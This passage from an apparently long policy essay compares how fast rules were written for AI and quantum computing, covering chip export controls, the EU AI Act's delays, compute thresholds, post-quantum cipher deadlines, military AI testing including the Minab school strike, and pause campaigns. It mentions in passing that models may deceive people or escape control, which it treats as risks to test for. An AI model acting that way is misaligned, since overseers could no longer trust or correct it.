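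The controls also give China a reason to close that gap. Its regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and a Chinese company has begun small-scale production of advanced memory. China has plenty of electricity to run less efficient chips, since it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Washington has avoided harsher measures partly because Beijing could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

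The controls have probably kept China short of chips, though as with CoCom, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They allow time for caution only if American laboratories then slow down, which the laboratories did not do in the first four years. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It can do both if China slows down more than it does. The aims are harder to combine in diplomacy, because the measures that slow China also give it a reason to distrust an American slowdown.

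### Containment, or a different race

Many Chinese commentators see the controls and the calls for a slowdown as one policy. Qi quotes Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, who argues that American companies want everyone else to slow down because staying ahead has become harder. Ma thinks no company will slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the debate as fear-mongering and vicious competition.

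Some evidence supports part of this objection. Amodei's essay asks for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". A Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan for staying ahead. The objection is weaker as an account of motives. A company that only wanted to hold back China could ask for export controls without offering to let outside inspectors into its own offices, as Anthropic has done. American technology companies have also used fear of China to argue against regulation, and have done so since 2018, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

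Transformer also doubts that China is racing for the same goal. Its government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that need not mean building superintelligence first. Chinese experts tend to think that AI is unlikely to overpower a state that can cut off its electricity and internet access. The government focuses on specific dangers such as cybercrime and biological weapons, and requires companies to register their models. Chinese companies compete mainly on price and how widely their models are used.

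Spending is consistent with this view. Heffernan cites a forecast that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for the leading Chinese ones. But a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips would also spend less, whatever its goal, so we can't infer China's goal from these figures. If China mainly wants cheap AI throughout its economy, an American delay at the frontier carries less military risk than the race story implies. The greater risk would be to American companies' sales, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the lost revenue.

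## How fast rules for AI and quantum computing were written

The American lead in AI models is a matter of months, but governments usually take years to write rules for a new technology. The European Union needed just over three years to pass its AI Act, and was still drafting it when the models it came to worry about most reached the public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, spent eight years choosing ciphers that could withstand a quantum computer, but still finished before anyone had built one that could break existing ciphers.

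### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft classified AI by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placing duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for models without a fixed purpose, which was reasonable when most AI systems did one job each. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the member states agreed on a position that left the details of any rules for general-purpose AI to a later measure. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the models themselves.

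In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on models in the EU's AI Act. They wanted codes of conduct instead, partly to protect French and German start-ups that hoped to compete with American laboratories. Under the compromise reached that December, developers must document every general-purpose model, and those with the largest models must also test them for serious dangers and report incidents. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

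The EU's duties for general-purpose models were added last but took effect first, in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Most high-risk duties, in the plan since 2021, were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* says the amendment was proposed in November 2025. Parliament and the member states approved it in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies selling hiring software will have had more than six and a half years to prepare since the first proposal in 2021.

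The preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025. Without the standards, a company knows that it must manage risks but not which tests will satisfy an inspector.

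Lawmakers also used the amendment to correct the Act's definition of a "safety component", which could have made a system high-risk when it only added convenience or efficiency to a product. The new definition excludes such functions. But the delay also enlarges the exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin, which applies as long as their design does not change significantly. Developers now have 12 to 16 more months to release systems that qualify.

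The same amendment banned AI apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers already understood the harm, and a ban did not have to wait for a technical standard. The postponement left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

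### American orders, bills and state laws

An American president can act faster than the EU by signing an order, but the next president can cancel it just as fast. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published eight weeks before ChatGPT, had no legal force. President Biden's legally binding executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later, and then told officials to remove policies that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

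Congress was slower, and none of the 150 AI bills from the 2023–24 Congress that Carvão and colleagues analysed became a general law on AI. State legislatures passed some AI laws of their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

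| Date | Rule | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 |
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint | Early GPT-3.5 models |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | OpenAI's o1 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
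| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties | Claude Mythos Preview |

The Commission designed the high-risk duties when GPT-3 was the leading model, and they will apply to systems many generations newer. This gap matters more for rules about the models themselves, whose dangers change with their abilities, than for rules about how models are used. A biased hiring tool harms applicants in the same way whatever model it runs on.

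In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei blames part of the American delay on ignorance. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their tests and report incidents, so that lawmakers could write stricter rules once they had evidence. Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, and Amodei thinks this provided that evidence. He estimates that government action is at least a year behind the technology.

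Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy supports the case for waiting. Amodei says that when a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, the unimportant ones can take up 95 per cent of the work while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can revise such a list far more easily than a legislature. Strict early rules would have bound his company, so he has an interest here, but he was also describing a failure of Anthropic's own policy.

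He now wants regulation modelled on aviation. Outside experts would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. If private organisations did the testing, the government would authorise and inspect them.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published it in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress. The White House accord of September bound only the six companies that had accepted it.

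### How compute thresholds age

Lawmakers have to decide which AI models are large enough to regulate. Most have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶, as do the laws in California and New York. Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and the threshold exempts companies that could never afford that much computing.

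Such a limit becomes outdated in two ways. Developers train ever larger models, so more of them cross it. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 was already above the EU's limit when negotiators agreed on it, and more than thirty models were above it by mid-2025. Developers also find more efficient methods, so a given ability takes less compute every year. Researchers found that, up to 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability fell by about two-thirds a year. If a legislature set the limit at the training compute of the largest existing model, and those rates continued, the limit would become outdated as follows.

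| Years after the law | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the model that prompted the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × the limit | 1 × the limit |
| 1 | 4 × | 1/3 |
| 2 | 16 × | 1/9 |
| 3 | 64 × | 1/27 |

After three years, a developer could use a twenty-seventh of the compute that triggers the law to build the model that first alarmed the legislature. The 1990s export limits on computers had only half of this problem, because processors got faster while the calculations needed for a weapon stayed the same. Whether to raise or lower an AI threshold depends on its purpose. A legislature that wants to watch for unknown dangers in the newest models should raise the threshold as the models grow. One that wants to stop a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, would have to lower it and regulate more small developers every year.

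Training compute is also an incomplete measure. It leaves out the computing a model does while answering, which newer models rely on for hard problems. It can understate the capability of a distilled model, whose developer has benefited from compute that another company used. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

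Lawmakers have tried to make the limits easier to adjust. The European Commission can change the EU's limit without a new law, and can apply the same duties to a smaller model it considers dangerous. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In Amodei's plan, compute only determines which models evaluators must test, and what happens next depends on the results. That is a better use of a rough measure, though a dangerous model below the limit would still escape testing.

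### The quantum attack

The danger from quantum computers was much easier to define. When a browser connects to a bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open line. One common method, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could recover them quickly.

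His method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it divides the powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic, and sometimes a second attempt with a different starting number.

RSA commonly uses numbers 617 digits long. At that length, the pattern of powers takes so long to repeat that an ordinary computer can't feasibly find the repetition. The best known attack using an ordinary computer needs about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A quantum computer can process a combination of many powers at once and make the wrong answers cancel out, as overlapping waves do, so a measurement shows how often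 the pattern repeats.

Ciphers that encrypt data after both sides have agreed on a key are much safer from quantum attack. The best quantum attack on AES-128, a common one, needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, most of which must be done in sequence. At a million steps a second, that would take more than half a million years. Governments therefore need to replace only part of their cryptography.

No existing quantum computer can break RSA, but the estimated number of qubits needed to do so has fallen quickly. Qubits are the quantum counterpart of bits. They are prone to errors, so a machine needs many physical qubits to produce a single reliable one.

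| Estimate published | Physical qubits to break 2048-bit RSA | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026, "Pinnacle" design | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| March 2026, atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026, "cat" qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The last figures come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which uses qubits designed to make one of the two main types of error very rare. The estimates assume different hardware, so they have fallen partly because the assumptions are more optimistic. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that the Pinnacle design needs connections between qubits that may be harder to build than a larger, simpler machine. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026)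 provides the estimate for atoms and reports that experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once but have run error-corrected calculations on at most 500.

### A contest for new ciphers

NIST began looking for replacements in 2015 and invited cryptographers to submit designs in 2016. It assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries, chose four in 2022 and published the first three standards on 13 August 2024 (NIST, 2024). The standards rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on either a quantum or an ordinary computer.

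NIST's long contest produced better standards. In February 2022 a researcher broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two others broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen its winners after three years, it might have standardized one of these. There is no comparable evidence that extra time improved an AI rule.

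The White House's *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing While Mitigating Risks* (2022), one of the two directives Biden signed that May, barred civilian agencies from buying quantum-resistant products for regular use until the standards were ready, but encouraged them to run tests. It also set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035.

### Deadlines that moved forward

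Agencies cannot wait for a code-breaking quantum computer to appear before they switch to new ciphers, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality, *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the switch takes, and *z* is the number of years until the computer exists. If the inequality holds, some secrets are already at risk.

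Past changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). An agency that finished in 2034, ten years after the first standards, would still have sent messages under the old ciphers that year. Any that had to stay secret for a decade would be exposed if a quantum computer able to break those ciphers arrived before 2044. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google thinks one could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. NIST started before such a computer existed, but probably too late to protect the secrets that must be kept longest.

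In June 2026 Trump brought forward the deadlines for the most important federal systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires these systems to use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Keys come first because a spy can store a message now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, whereas a forger can't fake a signature until then. The remaining systems have until 2035. In October NIST confirmed that organisations following its standards may use the old methods only at their own risk after 2030, and not at all after 2035.

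On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their change of encryption immediately. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* reports that three federal bodies said the same day that advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to current ciphers. A day later, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the new encryption standards after analysing new research on AI and cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work and advised most users to take a measured approach.

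Private companies have moved faster than many agencies. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, says quantum-resistant encryption already protects 73 per cent of the human traffic on its network. A few companies could achieve this by updating browsers and servers, but agencies first have to find every old device and program that uses the vulnerable ciphers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that GAO found in October that agencies had not prepared adequately.

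### Why the work on ciphers started early

Governments knew from Shor's proof what a quantum computer would be able to break decades before anyone could build one. AI regulators have no equivalent proof that a model of a certain size will be able to do a certain kind of harm. Cryptographers could also replace the vulnerable mathematics, and NIST already knew how to run the search for a replacement because it had chosen the AES cipher through an open contest between 1997 and 2000. Even so, NIST didn't call for replacement algorithms until 22 years after Shor's discovery, so knowing about the threat was not enough to make officials hurry.

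New ciphers also did not threaten American leadership, because they change the systems that a quantum computer might attack without slowing the laboratories trying to build one. The NSA, which had resisted strong encryption in the 1990s, needed the new ciphers to protect the government's own secrets. On the day Trump brought the deadlines forward, he signed a second order, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), to speed up quantum computing and build at least one machine for scientific research. The two policies conflict only if the machines arrive before the new ciphers are in place, although Rand saw mixed signals in a similar pair of directives in 2022. The case is therefore good evidence for preparing defences early, but it is little help in judging whether a state can slow a technology down.

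In September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export quantum computers with 34 or more working qubits if their error rates are low enough, with looser error limits for larger machines. Britain, France and several other allies adopted similar rules. Counting errors as well as qubits is an improvement on the single speed figure once used for supercomputers. But an ordinary large server can simulate 34 perfect qubits, so the limit covers machines far too small to break any cipher. It may slow a rival's progress towards a larger machine while depriving young American companies of sales they need. In his second order, Trump asks officials to coordinate such controls with allies and avoid unduly burdening American innovation.

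### Ignorance, lobbying and slow offices

Slower technological change would help most when rules are delayed because regulators don't yet understand the technology. The European Commission could not have written sensible rules for ChatGPT in 2021, and standards committees would have an easier job if AI systems stopped changing while they described them. Extra time would help less when a government wants to protect its own start-ups, or a president sees safety rules as an obstacle in a race. The campaigns against European rules on AI models in 2023 and American state AI laws in 2025 were about who should bear the burden of regulation, and a longer debate would not have settled that.

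The causes are hard to separate, because a company that dislikes a rule can truthfully say that the standards for it are not ready. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and a year later the EU granted part of it. The missing standards were probably the main reason. Large AI companies had strong reasons to oppose the duties for general-purpose models, but the EU kept those duties, for which a code of practice already existed. Late standards do not explain every concession. The amendment also moved machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the separate safety law for machinery, which lawmakers justified as a way to avoid overlapping rules.

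If the technology had moved more slowly, lawmakers might have finished better rules before the systems spread, or they might have felt less pressure to act. The dates alone cannot show which would have happened. The EU strengthened its draft because ChatGPT had alarmed people, and Amodei thinks American politicians became more willing to act only after Claude Mythos Preview.

Some delays had little to do with lack of knowledge or with opposition. Biden's 2022 directive gave the White House budget office a year from the release of the first standards, until August 2025, to tell agencies to plan their move to the new ciphers. Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026) notes that a draft existed by July 2025. The office issued the final version, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), on 24 June 2026, ten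 months late. That delay is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI models. Congress has been slow to promote quantum computing as well as to regulate AI. Its main law funding quantum research expired in 2023, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) says Congress had still not renewed it.

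## Military use: testing before deployment

Armed forces can put a new model or drone into service long before lawmakers agree on rules for it, and mistakes can start or widen a war. Rand worried most about this use. She wanted the United States to test such systems before buying or fielding them, whatever its rivals did. Her proposal restricts use but not research, so it may reduce a country's lead less than most other precautions would.

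### How computing could upset nuclear deterrence

Rand describes three ways advanced computing could threaten strategic stability, one of which is by strengthening cyberattacks. AI can keep an intrusion going for longer, and quantum computers could add brute force. A country that feared an attack on the computers controlling its nuclear weapons might doubt that it could retaliate. She adds that one country's clear lead, such as the one Washington wants to keep, could itself raise the risk of a crisis or an arms race.

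Another is data analysis. Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough would survive a first strike for them to retaliate. Software that sifts huge amounts of data might find those weapons. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
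|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker would need to be nearly perfect, which supports Rand's warning against outsized expectations. But the launchers may not be independent. If they all gave off the same radio signal, discovering that signal could expose them all. A government that merely believes its launchers are exposed might also plan to fire them early.

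The remaining danger is that faster combat leaves leaders less time to think and pushes them to rely on automated decisions. Cyberattack and data analysis could tempt a government to strike on purpose, while speed is more likely to cause a war that nobody intended. Rand gives the example of an army that deploys a drone swarm with a defect or an unchecked component. The drones might do something provocative, or an enemy might interfere with them, and the other country could then mistake a malfunction for an attack.

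Even a modest capability can drive an arms build-up if unclear signals lead a rival to overestimate it, as happened with the "missile gap". Exaggerating a system's abilities at home can also lead officials to choose strategies they would reject if they knew its limits.

### A standard that one country can adopt alone

Rand thought traditional arms control agreements unlikely while the two powers competed. She therefore asked the United States to define each technology clearly, choose metrics for its performance, and test it under the conditions of military use. The armed forces would not buy or deploy a system for strategic purposes until it met the standard.

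Requiring tests before military deployment, like requiring a wait before public release, delays a system's use but need not slow research. The rule is harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary weapons because developers replace models so often. If a new model appeared every four months, a six-month test of each one would end after its successor had appeared, and commanders would be tempted to skip the test. Retesting only what has changed would be quicker, but an update can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not expect.

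Rivals could read a published standard but could not easily tell whether a particular system had met it. The Pentagon has good reason to keep test results secret, because a list of failures would show an enemy where to attack. Testing might therefore prevent accidents without doing much to correct a rival's exaggerated fears. Rand recalls that learning the limits of missile defence early improved what officials said about it, though it could not curb demand for the weapons.

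She expects American standards to spread through universities, companies and allies, and thinks rivals might adopt them to check their own technology. This is plausible, because no military wants weapons that fail or attack its own troops. But a rival could run the same tests in secret, which would make its weapons safer without reassuring anyone else.

### Directives and declarations since 2023

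The Pentagon already had part of such a policy. On 25 January 2023 it updated Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive allows these weapons but requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

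Noah Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition affects which systems get a review. Software that recommends targets for people to approve is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it can influence more attacks than any single drone.

In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. More than fifty countries joined, but China and Russia did not, and the declaration is not binding. An early version promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries joined that November left this out. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a new set of principles for military AI, and neither the United States nor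 China was among them.

The United States and China have moved closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for such control in November 2024. China accepted a principle that its rivals had adopted first, as Rand hoped might happen with standards. But neither government probably gave up anything it wanted by making the promise, and neither can check the other's command system. The promise also doesn't cover the software a president would rely on to know whether an attack is under way.

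American policy has since put more emphasis on speed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes quickly, but they can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises faster adoption of AI and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier could therefore lose its contract for restricting a use it thinks its model is unfit for.

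The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require complete autonomy. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The latest public version dates from 2018, so a Chinese planner must weigh leaked plans for autonomy against an official denial. Rand thought this kind of ambiguity could encourage a build-up.

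### Buying weapons faster

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. It aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, and to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for use in war. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half in 2025.

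A memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 deals with defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation. They can give temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. Sharing test results saves time without lowering the standard, provided that the conditions match. The urgency is reasonable for a defensive weapon, since troops may die waiting for one, but it would be harder to justify for a swarm that could provoke a nuclear power.

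Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project will try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command authority over its own operational tests. Troops who will use a weapon know what to test it for, but a command under pressure to field weapons quickly also has a reason to pass them. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

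### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Maven helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

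That day two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. The article draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures.

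The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so Maven received the site listed as a military facility. Staff once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this attack Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information.

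Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian deaths by roughly 90 per cent. At Central Command, which ran the attack, the team went from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the school site.

Palantir told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Former officers quoted by Military Times blamed humans and stale data, not AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. These accounts are compatible.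 People left a false record in the database, the software passed it on quickly, and other people trusted the result too much.

The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March and had nearly finished it months before the autumn. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers would hold the report back until after the elections of 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), a partisan account. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. United Nations investigators published their conclusions in September. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and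 said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### Speed, testing and a single strike

Whether Rand's tests would have saved the school depends on what the testers looked for. Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times, but the officials' account of Minab describes a different kind of error. To catch it, testers would have had to feed outdated records into the system, give real staff a realistic deadline, and see whether anyone noticed. A test of the software alone, or of Claude before its public release, would probably have missed the problem.

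The case is also weak evidence for slowing AI development. The database had been wrong for about nine years, and the rush came from an order for an overwhelming first attack. More checking would have taken days or weeks. At an hour per target, ten reviewers could have checked 1,000 targets in 100 hours each. Such a delay could spoil a surprise attack, but it would not reduce a lead in AI research. Nobody knows whether a review would have identified the school, though reviewers could have found its website and the satellite images.

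One strike cannot show whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common. In 1988, without any AI, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and in 2021 a misdirected American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. A fair comparison needs the number of errors per target with and without the software. Even a lower error rate might not save lives. If Maven halved the rate but tripled the number of targets, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half.

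Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. The Pentagon can use its inquiry to improve Maven without publishing the findings. But if they stay unpublished, Congress, allied armies and outside experts cannot judge whether the Pentagon has done so, or use the findings to write better tests.

### A false report and a line to Beijing

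An incident with a Chinese ship is closer to the accidental escalation that Rand feared. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report warned that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, and it combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as an official report. Armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

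The story comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. If it is accurate, much of the harm came from the standard format, which made unverified chatbot output look like checked intelligence. Experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* said the government had no single standard for verifying what such tools produce. Requiring analysts to label AI-generated findings and confirm them against the original source would add minutes or hours to their work and would not slow any laboratory.

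A direct line to the other government could help when such checks fail. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, alongside a separate channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. An officer could ask his counterpart about a stray drone or a suspicious cargo before acting, but this helps only if someone answers in time and he has reason to believe the reply.

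## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to December 2026

Weapons tests and crisis lines do not slow AI research. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and eventually the heads of AI companies have tried to slow the research itself. These attempts are the closest thing to a trial of pacing, but nobody planned them as one, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies involved.

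### The six-month pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

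No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may, for its own reasons, have done part of what the signatories wanted. Outsiders could not have checked this, because the letter did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4, and no inspector had access to the laboratories' training runs.

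Most later appeals avoided the question of speed. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a summit in Seoul a year later, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits that each company set for itself. In October 2025, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, went further and joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

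Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, models were capable enough that researchers could learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

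Amodei's argument is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, and it is stronger for technical research than for law. In 2023 European lawmakers were still drafting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and would have benefited from a six-month pause. A pause might also have delayed every subsequent model, giving researchers some of the extra time later, when they could use it. But companies would have kept buying chips and collecting ideas, so they could have made up part of the delay afterwards. Amodei also had a stake in the outcome, since his company was one of those the signatories wanted to stop.

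### Amodei's plan

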